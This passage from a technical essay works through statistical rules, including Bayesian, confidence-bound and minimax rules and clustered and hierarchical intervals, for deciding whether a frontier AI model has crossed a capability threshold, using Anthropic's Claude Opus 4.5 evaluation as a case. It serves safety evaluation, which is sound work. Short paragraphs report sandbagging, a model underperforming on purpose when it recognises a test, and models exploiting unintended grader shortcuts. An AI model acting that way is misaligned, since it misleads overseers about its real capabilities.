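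### Three ways to set the trade-off

The expected-cost formula requires a probability and a cost ratio, and people may dispute both. Statisticians have devised criteria that require less, but all of them still need some idea of how likely each score would be for a model that has reached the threshold and for one that hasn't.

To compare them, suppose again that the true score is either 70%, which reaches the threshold, or 50%, which doesn't. The table shows how many of the 20 tasks a model would have to pass before the developer declared that it had reached the threshold. Where it matters how bad each error is, a miss counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

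| Criterion | What else the developer must specify | Passes required |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | Cost ratio and prior probability | 10 if the prior is 50%; 13 if it is 10% |
| Cap misses at 5%, then minimise false alarms | Which error to cap, and where | 11 |
| Cap false alarms at 5%, then minimise misses | Which error to cap, and where | 15 |
| Minimise the worst case | Cost ratio | 11 |

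**Minimising expected cost** makes use of everything the developer knows. Lockhart (2001), in *Hypothesis Testing and Decision Theory*, gives the general rule. In the terms used here, the developer declares when

$$\frac{\text{chance of this score if reached}}{\text{chance of this score if not reached}} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{FA}}{\pi\,C_M},$$

where $\pi$ is the prior probability that the model has reached the threshold. This is equivalent to the earlier formula, but it separates the evidence on the left from the prior and the costs on the right. Halving the prior odds has the same effect as halving the cost ratio. Two reviewers who disagree about a verdict may therefore agree completely about the costs.

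**Capping one error** comes from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). The developer sets a maximum rate for one error, then chooses the rule that makes the other error as rare as possible. This requires neither a prior nor an explicit statement of how much worse one error is than the other, but the result can depend heavily on which error the developer caps. In the example, capping misses at 5% produces a false alarm for 41% of models with a true score of 50%. Capping false alarms at 5%, the usual convention in research, misses 58% of models with a true score of 70%.

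Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They thought mathematics could show how to control the errors, but left the balance between them to the investigator. In slides published by cemmap, a British centre for econometric research, Manski and Tetenov ask why researchers conventionally allow one error 1% or 5% of the time and the other 10% or 20%. They object that error rates alone ignore the size of the losses. Neyman and Pearson's guarantee also concerns how often errors occur in the long run, but a company may make only a few declarations before one matters a great deal.

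**Minimising the worst case** requires the losses from a false alarm and a miss, but no prior. For each possible passing score, the developer calculates the expected loss if the model has reached the threshold and if it hasn't, and takes the larger figure. It then chooses the passing score with the smallest such figure. With a passing score of 11, the expected loss is at most 0.43 times the loss from a false alarm, whether or not the model has reached the threshold. Drbohlav, Matas and Hlaváč (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Methods*, show that this method amounts to minimising expected loss under the least favourable prior.

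The decision depends on how the developer defines the worst case. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, distinguishes the worst outcome from the worst *regret*. Regret is how much worse an outcome is than the best one achievable in the same circumstances. The calculation above uses regret. A developer that looked only at outcomes might decide that having a model over the threshold is worse than any false alarm, even with every precaution in place. It would then declare every model over the threshold, whatever the scores, because declaring is the only way to improve the worst outcome. Manski prefers regret because a decision with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every case.

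Minimising expected cost is the best of the three when reviewers can defend even a rough prior. Drbohlav and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that may be friendly or hostile, where observers can estimate what each would look like but may have no meaningful prior. AI developers usually know more, because they have scores from earlier models. If the reviewers can't agree on a prior, minimising the worst regret is a sensible fallback. The advantage of an error cap is that a developer can publish it in advance and outsiders can check whether a proposed test stays within it.

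Drbohlav and colleagues also describe a method that caps both error rates and allows the verdict "do not know". With both caps at 5%, the developer in the example would declare the capability reached at 15 or more passes and rule it out at 10 or fewer. The verdict for the model with 13 passes would be "do not know", and the developer would use its default.

### Different cut-offs for cheap and costly responses

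A developer could set different cut-offs for different responses. Weaker evidence would be enough for an early warning, which might mean telling its board and the government, restricting access to the model and starting the security work that takes longest. The full response, such as a halt to development, would require stronger evidence.

Suppose the costs, in arbitrary units and compared with the best response in each case, are as follows.

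| Response | Cost if the model has reached the threshold | Cost if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 0 |
| Early warning | 20 | 5 |
| Full response | 0 | 65 |

Issuing an early warning instead of doing nothing saves 45 units if the model has reached the threshold and wastes 5 if it hasn't. The ratio of savings to waste is 9, so the developer should issue the warning if the probability that the model has reached the threshold is above 10%. Moving from the warning to the full response saves another 20 units if the model has reached the threshold and wastes another 60 if it hasn't. That ratio is one third, so the developer should move to the full response only if the probability is above 75%.

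If the full response were the only one available, the developer would use it whenever the probability that the system had reached the level was above 50%. At 69%, its expected loss would be about 20 units, compared with about 15 for the early warning. The early warning helps more when the evidence is weaker. At 30%, the expected loss would be 19.5 units for doing nothing and 9.5 for the warning.

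This also addresses much of the worry about false alarms. Most early warnings might prove unnecessary, but they would impose little burden and nobody would have presented them as findings. If the developer's probabilities were accurate, at least three quarters of its full declarations would be correct.

Other fields have long used more than one cut-off. Under Pauker and Kassirer's approach, doctors withhold treatment when a disease is improbable, treat when it is probable enough, and order a test in between if the test is worth its risks. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, a company in the middle range must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI company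 in the middle range might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough evaluations.

AI companies already respond in stages, but often at their own discretion. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described non-expert, discusses how Anthropic added protections for Claude Mythos 5 even though it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. A company needs evidence about almost the whole process of making a weapon to declare that threshold crossed, but one missing step is enough to conclude that it hasn't been. The post proposes earlier warning levels based on things a company can measure, such as how much human correction a model needs.

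A company could similarly issue an early warning for research ability when a model can carry out an experiment that a researcher has designed, well before the model can run a research programme. But the company should specify in advance what would trigger the full response. Otherwise it could answer every new piece of evidence with another warning and never make the more burdensome declaration that the model has reached the capability level.

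## Three rules for reading one set of scores

Choosing a cost ratio settles how sure a developer should be before it declares that a model has reached the capability level. But a test produces a score, not a probability, so the developer also needs a rule for turning the score into a verdict. Under a *point-estimate rule*, it compares the measured score with the line. Under a *confidence-bound rule*, it compares the lower or upper end of a confidence interval with the line. Under a *Bayesian rule*, it calculates the probability that the true score is above the line and declares if that probability is high enough. The 13 passes out of 20 lead to a declaration under some of these rules but not others.

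### From 13 passes to a verdict

Let $k$ be the number of passes, $n$ the number of tasks and $L$ the line. Under the point-estimate rule, the developer declares that the model has reached the capability level if $k/n \geq L$. The model passed 65% of the tasks and the line is 60%, so the developer declares.

For a confidence-bound rule, the developer first has to calculate the bound. The 95% lower bound is the true score $p$ at which a model would have only a 5% chance of passing as many tasks as this one did:

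$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

For 13 passes out of 20, the 95% lower bound is 44%. The 95% upper bound is 82%, the true score at which a model would have only a 5% chance of passing 13 or fewer. Each bound is one-sided and has a 5% chance of error, whereas a two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end.

The developer's default for inconclusive evidence determines which bound matters. A developer that presumes the capability is absent declares that the system has it only if the lower bound reaches the threshold. Here the lower bound of 44% falls short, so that developer would not declare. A developer that presumes the capability is present declares unless the upper bound is below the threshold, so it would declare here because the upper bound of 82% is not below it.

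The Bayesian rule needs a prior. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every true score from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After $k$ passes and $n-k$ failures, the posterior is a bell-like curve called the Beta distribution, with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. Here it is Beta(14, 8), and the probability that the true score is above the line is the share of its area to the right of 60%:

$$P(p>0.6)=\frac{\int_{0.6}^{1}p^{13}(1-p)^{7}\,dp}{\int_{0}^{1}p^{13}(1-p)^{7}\,dp}\approx 0.65.$$

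This probability equals the measured score only by coincidence. The reviewer who thought the true score was either 50% or 70% had a different prior, and so reached a probability of 69% from the same results.

A developer with a cost ratio of 9 has a cut-off of 10%, and one with a cost ratio of one third has a cut-off of 75%. At a probability of 65%, only the first would declare. In terms of passes, the first would declare at 10 or more and the second at 14 or more.

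### How often each rule gives the wrong verdict

The table shows how often a developer would misjudge a model 10 points below the line and one 10 points above it.

| Rule | Passes needed to declare | False alarms, true score 50% | Misses, true score 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 12 | 25% | 11% |
| Lower bound | 17 | 0.1% | 89% |
| Upper bound | 8 | 87% | 0.1% |
| Bayesian, cost ratio 9 | 10 | 59% | 2% |
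| Bayesian, cost ratio 1/3 | 14 | 6% | 39% |

None of the rules keeps both false alarms and misses low, because each sets a required number of passes. Requiring one more pass prevents some false alarms but turns some correct declarations into misses. Neyman and Pearson proved that when the choice is between two specific possibilities, such as true scores of 50% and 70%, no rule using the same 20 results can have fewer misses than a rule of this kind without having more false alarms.

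A developer that chooses one of these rules is implicitly weighing misses against false alarms, even if it never discusses how bad each would be. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian rule requires 12 passes, like the point-estimate rule, if a miss is 1.1 to 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. It requires 8 passes, like the upper-bound rule, if a miss is 27 to 80 times as bad. It requires 17 passes, like the lower-bound rule, only if a false alarm is 26 to 90 times as bad as a miss. Few people who worry about catastrophic misuse would endorse that last range, but a developer can end up in it just by following the scientific convention of asking for 95% confidence.

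Using the wrong rule can greatly increase the average loss. Suppose that half of the models a developer tests have a true score of 50% and half have 70%, and that a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. The average loss per model is then 0.37 under the Bayesian rule based on those losses, 0.44 under the upper-bound rule, 0.64 under the point-estimate rule and 4.0 under the lower-bound rule.

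The way to reduce both errors at once is to collect more evidence. With 80 independent tasks instead of 20, the error rates become:

| Rule | Passes needed out of 80 | False alarms, true score 50% | Misses, true score 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 48 | 5% | 2% |
| Lower bound | 56 | 0.02% | 45% |
| Upper bound | 41 | 46% | 0.01% |
| Bayesian, cost ratio 9 | 43 | 29% | 0.07% |

The three rules require more similar scores as the number of tasks grows. With 20 tasks, the required score ranges from 40% under the upper-bound rule to 85% under the lower-bound rule. With 80, it ranges from 51% to 70%. Even with 80 tasks, the lower-bound rule misses nearly half of the models with a true score of 70%, so a developer that wants both a strict guarantee against false alarms and few misses needs a much larger suite than most can afford.

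No suite is large enough to show reliably whether a model has reached the level if its true score is exactly on the line. Manufacturers face the same problem when deciding whether a production process is precise enough to approve. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) shows that a fixed cut-off applied to a point estimate approves such a borderline process about half the time, which makes the decision effectively random. In the 20-task example, a model on the line passes 60% of the time, because a score of exactly 12 counts as a pass. A wrong verdict is less serious in these cases, because a model exactly on the line by definition fits either verdict almost equally well.

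### The case for and against each rule

The point-estimate rule is easy to publish, and anyone can check the verdict by counting passes. The developer can't influence it by choosing a favourable statistical method, and a cautious developer can set a lower line. But the rule ignores how much evidence lies behind the score. It gives the same verdict for 13 passes out of 20 as for 1,300 out of 2,000, although the second result leaves almost no doubt that the true score is above 60%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a 25% line. It asks whether anyone would really consider a model that scores 24.9% harmless and one that scores 25.1% risky, and argues that point estimates don't help in such close calls.

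Under the lower-bound rule, a developer will declare at most 5% of the time for any true score below the line, and this guarantee requires no prior. It is valuable when a declaration would halt development, or when the developer has to convince a sceptical outsider that the model has the capability. For a safety threshold, however, the rule gives a developer that would rather not declare an incentive to run a small suite, because greater uncertainty makes a declaration less likely. With a line of 60% and only five tasks, even a perfect score would not lead to a declaration.

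The upper-bound rule reverses the incentive. A developer that wants to avoid a declaration has to collect enough evidence to rule the capability out, so uncertainty counts against the party with the best access to the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy of treating a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise had the same effect. On a small suite, the rule also causes many false alarms. A model with a true score of 40% would pass 8 or more of the 20 tasks, enough to trigger a declaration, 58% of the time. If the response is expensive, a developer that has to declare for a model that weak will soon look for a way around the rule.

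To weigh the two errors, the developer needs the probability that this model has reached the capability level, and only the Bayesian rule uses it. The developer can compare this posterior probability with the cut-off for each possible response and update it when new evidence arrives. A 95% confidence interval does not provide such a probability, because it does not mean that the true score has a 95% probability of lying in that particular interval.

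The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer must choose a prior, and could choose one that gives the verdict it prefers. Researchers disagree about the uniform prior. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, use it so that only the test results determine the error bars, and warn that a more specific prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that the analyst has to state a prior openly, where others can criticise it. They also doubt that all levels of performance are ever equally likely, since evaluators usually know roughly how hard a test is and how similar models have done. In the example, using the uniform prior means starting with a 40% chance that the model is above the line. That may be far too high for a small, cheap model and too low for the successor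 to one that scored 58%.

The Bayesian rule is the best of these for a developer that can defend a cost ratio, provided the developer publishes the prior and the cut-off before the test. A uniform prior is a reasonable starting point when nothing better is available, and forecasts from earlier models can replace it later. The upper-bound rule is a good substitute when outsiders don't trust the developer to choose a prior and the response isn't burdensome. The lower-bound rule is suitable mainly for drastic responses, and the point-estimate rule mainly for large suites, on which all the rules give nearly the same answer.

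### Intervals for small suites

All of these rules except the point-estimate rule depend on describing the uncertainty well, and the most familiar way to calculate it works badly on small suites. The *normal approximation* treats the measured score as if it came from a bell curve centred on the true score, and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured score. It relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues), which guarantees that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but doesn't guarantee this for an average of 20.

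The failure is clearest when a model passes all 20 tasks. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and wrongly rules out any lower true score. A model with a true score of 90% has a 12% chance of passing all 20. Mostly for that reason, its nominal 95% interval contains the true score only 88% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in results from a real 20-question test of tool use, where some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 100%.

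They then simulated 80,000 sets of results, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions in each, to see how often different intervals contained the true score. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it too rarely at every size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed results, also did badly. It can't estimate the uncertainty in a perfect score, because every redraw from 20 passes contains 20 passes.

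Two better methods have been available since the 1920s and 1930s. The *Wilson interval* contains every true score that would put the measured score within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the one implied by that true score and not by the measured one. Solving for the ends gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}},$$

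where $\hat p$ is the measured score and $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval, or 1.645 for a one-sided bound. The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial probabilities directly, as in the calculation of the 44% and 82% bounds. It contains the true score at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than it needs to be.

| Method | 95% interval for 13 of 20 | 95% interval for 20 of 20 |
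|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 44% to 86% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 43% to 82% | 84% to 100% |
| Exact | 41% to 85% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 43% to 82% | 84% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian one, which did about equally well in their simulations. Arawjo (2026) compared many methods on samples of 15 to 100 in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass-or-fail score. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and built software that does not report any statistics for fewer than 15. A suite of 20 research tasks is just above that minimum.

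The choice between good methods can still change a verdict. Sixteen passes out of 20 give an exact lower bound of 59.9%, just below the 60% line, but a Wilson lower bound of 62%. Eight passes give an exact upper bound just above 60% and a Wilson upper bound of 58%. A developer that switched from exact to Wilson bounds could therefore rule the capability in with 16 passes instead of 17, and rule it out with as many as 8 instead of 7. Since neither method is wrong, the developer should name the one it will use before it sees the scores.

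### Related tasks and repeated runs

All these intervals are calculated as if the tasks were independent. In research suites they often aren't, because writing several tasks around one code base or dataset takes less work than starting from scratch for each. A single error about how the code base works may then cause a model to fail every task that uses it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard remedy from the social sciences to AI testing. For each group $c$, let $D_c$ be the number of tasks the model passed minus the number it would have passed at its overall pass rate. The *clustered standard error* is

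$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

The clustered standard error equals the ordinary one when each group has only one task. It is larger when tasks in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, because their deviations add up instead of cancelling out. Miller found that it was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

A simpler formula is useful for planning. If each group contains $m$ tasks and the correlation between results in the same group is $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. If the 20 tasks come from 5 code bases, with 4 tasks each, and $\rho$ is 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The standard error then rises from 11 points to 15, and the 20 tasks give about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones.

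In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well such predictions work on real results. In one experiment, Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems either from 100 templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. Ordinary 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, but with 10 templates they contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was milder on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, where 40 tasks from 2 repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

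Clustered methods are least reliable when a suite has only a few groups, which is also when they are most needed. It is hard to estimate how much groups differ from a few of them, and impossible from one. Qiu found that intervals based on resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53% of the time with 2 repositories and never with 1. Using 10 earlier systems' results on the same tasks to estimate the correlation, and widening the ordinary interval to account for it, raised the figure to 94% or 95%. A developer that has already run its suite on several older models has the data to do this.

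Repeated runs of the same task are also related. If a developer runs each of the 20 tasks six times and treats the 120 results as independent, it will calculate a standard error of about 4 points. That is too small, because the runs share the same 20 tasks. Miller shows that repetition removes only the noise within each task. When difficulty is spread evenly, six runs cut the variance by 5/9, and unlimited runs would cut it by only 2/3. Six runs would therefore reduce the standard error from 11 points to about 7, and no number of runs would reduce it below about 6. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends piloting with two or three runs per problem, then checking whether more runs would help and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

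The right width for the interval also depends on what the developer wants to know. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that, when researchers pooled repeated runs of code tests, the resulting interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for performance on those particular problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards agency now distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy that generalises beyond it. A capability threshold concerns research work in general, so declaring that a system has reached it requires the wider interval, which accounts for new problems.

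### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* estimates each group's score and the spread between groups at the same time. Suppose the 20 tasks fall into four research areas of 5 tasks each, and the AI system passes 5, 4, 3 and 1 of them. Taken separately, the scores are 100%, 80%, 60% and 20%, but a percentage based on 5 tasks is not very reliable. Treating all 20 tasks as interchangeable would hide a possible weakness in the last area. A hierarchical model pulls each area's estimate part of the way towards the overall average, which is known as partial pooling.

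The more the areas seem to differ, the less the model pulls their estimates toward the overall average. If it gives that average, 65%, the same weight as 10 extra tasks in each area, the estimate for the first area falls from 100% to (5 + 6.5) / 15, or 77%, and the estimate for the last rises from 20% to 50%. With 50 tasks in each area instead of 5, the 10 extra tasks would change the estimates much less.

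Luettgau and colleagues designed their HiBayES software for this kind of analysis, including tests with fewer than 20 results. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling the questions gives about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical model gives the two subjects equal weight, so its overall estimate is about 65%, with a much wider interval. If the line were 70%, the two analyses would lead to opposite conclusions. The difference here comes from a judgment about how much each subject should count, which the developer ought to make when it designs the suite.

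Governments are starting to encourage such methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by NIST, the American standards agency, argues for stating the statistical model explicitly. It also uses a related kind of model to estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. These estimates could help a developer notice, for example, that three of its tasks account for most of the uncertainty.

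There is encouraging but limited evidence that hierarchical models give accurate intervals on very small suites. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, a Bayesian model that allowed for the groups was the only method whose intervals were accurate at every sample size. However, they generated the data from the same kind of model they fitted, with the same priors. Real suites won't match the model as closely, so the intervals may be less accurate. With only four research areas, the results also show little about how much areas differ in general, so the prior for that spread can strongly affect the answer. The analyst should try several priors and report whether the verdict changes.

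Many research tasks also award partial credit, which a pass-or-fail model can't represent. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the Beta calculation to several categories, such as fail, partial success and full success. The developer gives each category a weight and obtains a posterior for the weighted score without simulation.

### A score of 0.604 against a line of 0.6

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model reaches if it can do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. One test was an internal suite of small research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of projects its staff had done. The overall score was a weighted average of the task scores, which allowed partial credit, with more weight on better tasks and those covering crucial skills. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports a score of 0.604, "narrowly surpassing our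 rule-out threshold of 0.6".

Anthropic set the 0.6 threshold conservatively, so that it could be confident that any model scoring lower was not at AI R&D-4. A higher score meant that the model needed closer scrutiny, not that it had reached AI R&D-4. The company also admitted that the boundary between weak and strong performance on the suite was subjective.

Anthropic's description of the result includes neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error, but no realistic suite could distinguish 0.604 from 0.6. With pass-or-fail tasks, the developer would need about 60,000 of them to reduce the standard error to half the gap. Suppose the standard error was 5 points, which would be good for a small suite. With a flat prior, the probability that the true score was above the line would be about 53% for a score of 0.604 and about 47% for a score of 0.596. Under the point-estimate rule, those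 two scores lead to different treatment. Under an upper-bound rule with the same standard error, Anthropic could have ruled the capability out only at a score below about 0.52.

Other results were also close to their lines or well past them. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of 45 of the hardest problems from SWE-bench Verified, or 47%, just short of the 50% line. If the 45 outcomes were independent, the 95% upper bound would be about 59%, so this result did not rule out the capability either. The model crossed the line on most tasks in a separate machine-learning engineering suite, and Anthropic concluded that the suite was no longer useful for ruling the capability out.

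Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold. It relied on a survey in which none of 18 heavy users on its staff thought the model could do the whole job of a junior researcher. It also expected the model to lack the judgment, collaboration and coherence over several weeks that the job needs. These are reasonable grounds, because the suite tested short tasks and the threshold described a whole job.

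Anthropic also considered it noteworthy that the model had "just barely reached" the lines instead of greatly exceeding them, but this argument was weaker. The description fits the score of 0.604 but not the engineering suite, where the line was a fourfold speed-up and the model made a language-model training program run 16.5 times as fast. A narrow margin on a noisy test is also poor evidence that the true score is close to the line. With a standard error of 0.05, a measured score of 0.604 is quite compatible with a true score of 0.68.

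The stakes were modest for such a decision, because a declaration would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. Anthropic had not prepared the full case but believed it could. It also promised to write reports of that standard for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it would no longer need to make "difficult calls about edge cases" near this threshold. It has judged later models against its revised research threshold, and in July 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff.

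## Allowing for scores that understate or overstate ability

A confidence interval around Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0.604 would have shown how much the score might change on another set of similar tasks. An interval covers only random error, such as the luck of which tasks the developer picked. It leaves out *systematic* errors, which push the score in the same direction every time. The size of the push is the *bias*. The score would understate the model's research ability if Anthropic had given it too little time or poor tools, and would overstate that ability if the tasks were easier than real research.

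### Why a larger test does not help

So far, the true score has meant a model's pass rate on unlimited tasks of the same kind, run in the same way. A capability threshold concerns the model's *ability*, which is its pass rate on real research tasks with a good set-up. If a model's ability is 65%, but the developer's tools are so poor that it would pass only 57% of tasks in the long run, its true score understates its ability by 8 points. Adding more tasks would not close this gap.

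| Tasks | Typical 95% Wilson interval | How often the interval contains 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points either side | 90% |
| 80 | 11 points either side | 68% |
| 2,000 | 2 points either side | Almost never |

Testing on 2,000 tasks gives the developer a narrow interval around a score that understates the system's ability. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help, because every run uses the same poor tools.

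### Scores that are too low

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools and software for organising its work. The *elicitation gap*, the difference between the score a model got and the score it would get with a better set-up, can be very large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some tasks the set-up made much more difference than the model version. A developer could therefore reach a capability threshold by improving the set-up, without any new training.

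Models also score lower when they run out of tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much six models' scores rose when the UK's AI Security Institute gave them far more tokens than testers usually do.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Larger limit | Average gain in points |
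|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had generous limits, so raising them made little difference. But raising a small limit doesn't always produce a large gain, as the medical benchmark shows. A developer can't assume that a correction from one benchmark applies to its own research tasks.

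A developer also can't safely reuse a correction measured on an older model. On FrontierMath, the spread around the average gain was 11 points, almost as large as the gain, and the sample had only 12 problems. The two oldest models tended to stop improving early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget may increasingly understate the ability of newer models. If a developer measured an 8-point gap on last year's model, the gap on this year's could well be larger.

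Some thresholds imply how much computing a fair test should allow. Anthropic's research threshold covers a model that can replace the staff at up to five times their cost. If a task takes an expert two days and costs $1,500 in salary, a test that stops the model after $50 of computing gives little evidence of whether the model meets the threshold. A limit nearer $7,500 would fit the threshold's wording better.

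A model may also do badly on purpose because it recognises that it is being tested, which is called *sandbagging*. This is harder to correct than a small token budget, because a model can hold back at any budget. The bias may also grow with ability, since a more capable model is probably better at recognising tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" its own section in the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For research ability, a developer can compare test results with the model's everyday work, a useful check that is mostly unavailable for weapons. If a model regularly debugs experiments for the staff but fails similar problems in the test, something is probably wrong with the test or with the model's effort.

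### Scores that are too high

A model may have trained on tasks very similar to those in the test. Suppose that 4 of the 20 tasks in the running example closely resemble published problems, and the model passed all 4. It passed 9 of the other 16, or 56%, which is below the line. If we leave out those 4 tasks, the probability that the model is above the line, with a uniform prior, falls from 65% to 36%.

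A model may also satisfy the grader without doing the task as intended. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, but used an unintended shortcut on two. The company's experts read the transcripts and counted both as solved, because the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and the model could probably have solved them properly. Counting them is reasonable when the aim is to rule a capability out, since it makes the test more cautious, but leaving them out would be safer when the aim is to rule a capability in.

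Test tasks are usually tidier than real research, because somebody has already chosen the question and set up the code, and there is a clear way to score the answer. Google DeepMind uses part of RE-Bench to track research ability, but acknowledges that the benchmark covers a narrow subset of what AI researchers do. The company therefore uses low scores to rule the capability out, but doesn't treat a high score as enough to rule it in.

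Efforts to elicit more from a model can inflate its score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. The larger gain is a fair measure of ability if the real job provides the same feedback, as it might when a researcher can run the code and see whether it works, but not if the job is to answer a research question whose answer nobody knows yet.

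Picking the best of several scores can also overstate ability. Anthropic looked at every version of Claude Opus 4, which guards against missing a strength that only some versions show, but some of the best scores will be lucky. If five equally able versions each attempt the same 20 tasks once, and the tasks vary evenly in difficulty, luck alone will put the best score about 10 percentage points too high on average.

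### Putting the bias into the rule

The simplest correction is to move the line by a *safety margin*. If the developer thinks the test understates ability by 8 points, it compares the results with 52% instead of 60%. Let $p$ be the long-run score on the test and $b$ the bias, so that ability is $p+b$. Then

$$P(p+b>0.60)=P(p>0.60-b).$$

The 13 passes gave a posterior of Beta(14, 8) for $p$. If scores understate ability by 8 points, the line drops from 60% to 52%, and the probability that $p$ is above it rises from 65% to 87%. If scores overstate ability by 8 points instead, the probability would fall to 35%.

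| Assumed bias | Probability of being above the line | Verdict with a 50% cut-off | Verdict with a 75% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 8 points too low | 87% | Declare | Declare |
| None | 65% | Declare | Don't declare |
| Score 8 points too high | 35% | Don't declare | Don't declare |

A developer that isn't sure whether its scores understate or overstate ability can allow for both. Under the confidence-bound rules, it could rule the capability out with 7 or fewer passes and rule it in with 17 or more. With an allowance of 8 points each way, it would need 6 or fewer to rule it out and 18 or more to rule it in.

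Using a fixed margin assumes that the bias is known exactly, which it never is. The developer can instead give the bias a probability distribution. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the score is 8 points too low, a 25% chance that it is 16 points too low and a 25% chance that it is accurate. In these three cases, the probability that the system is above the line is 87%, 97% and 65% respectively, and the weighted average is 84%.

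That is close to the 87% from the fixed margin, because random error dominates in a test of 20 tasks. In a large test, the two methods can give very different results. Suppose a model passes 1,100 of 2,000 tasks, or 55%. With a fixed correction of 8 points, the probability that the model is above the line is more than 99%. With the distribution, it is only about 75%, because there is a one-in-four chance that the score needs no correction and the model is really at 55%, below the line. Adding tasks would not raise that figure much, so the developer would have to learn more about the bias.

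When several biases are at work, a bell-curve approximation is convenient. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the posterior for the test score, here 63.6 and 10 points, and let $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ be the same quantities for the total bias. If the errors are independent,

$$P(\text{ability}>L)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+\mu_b-L}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

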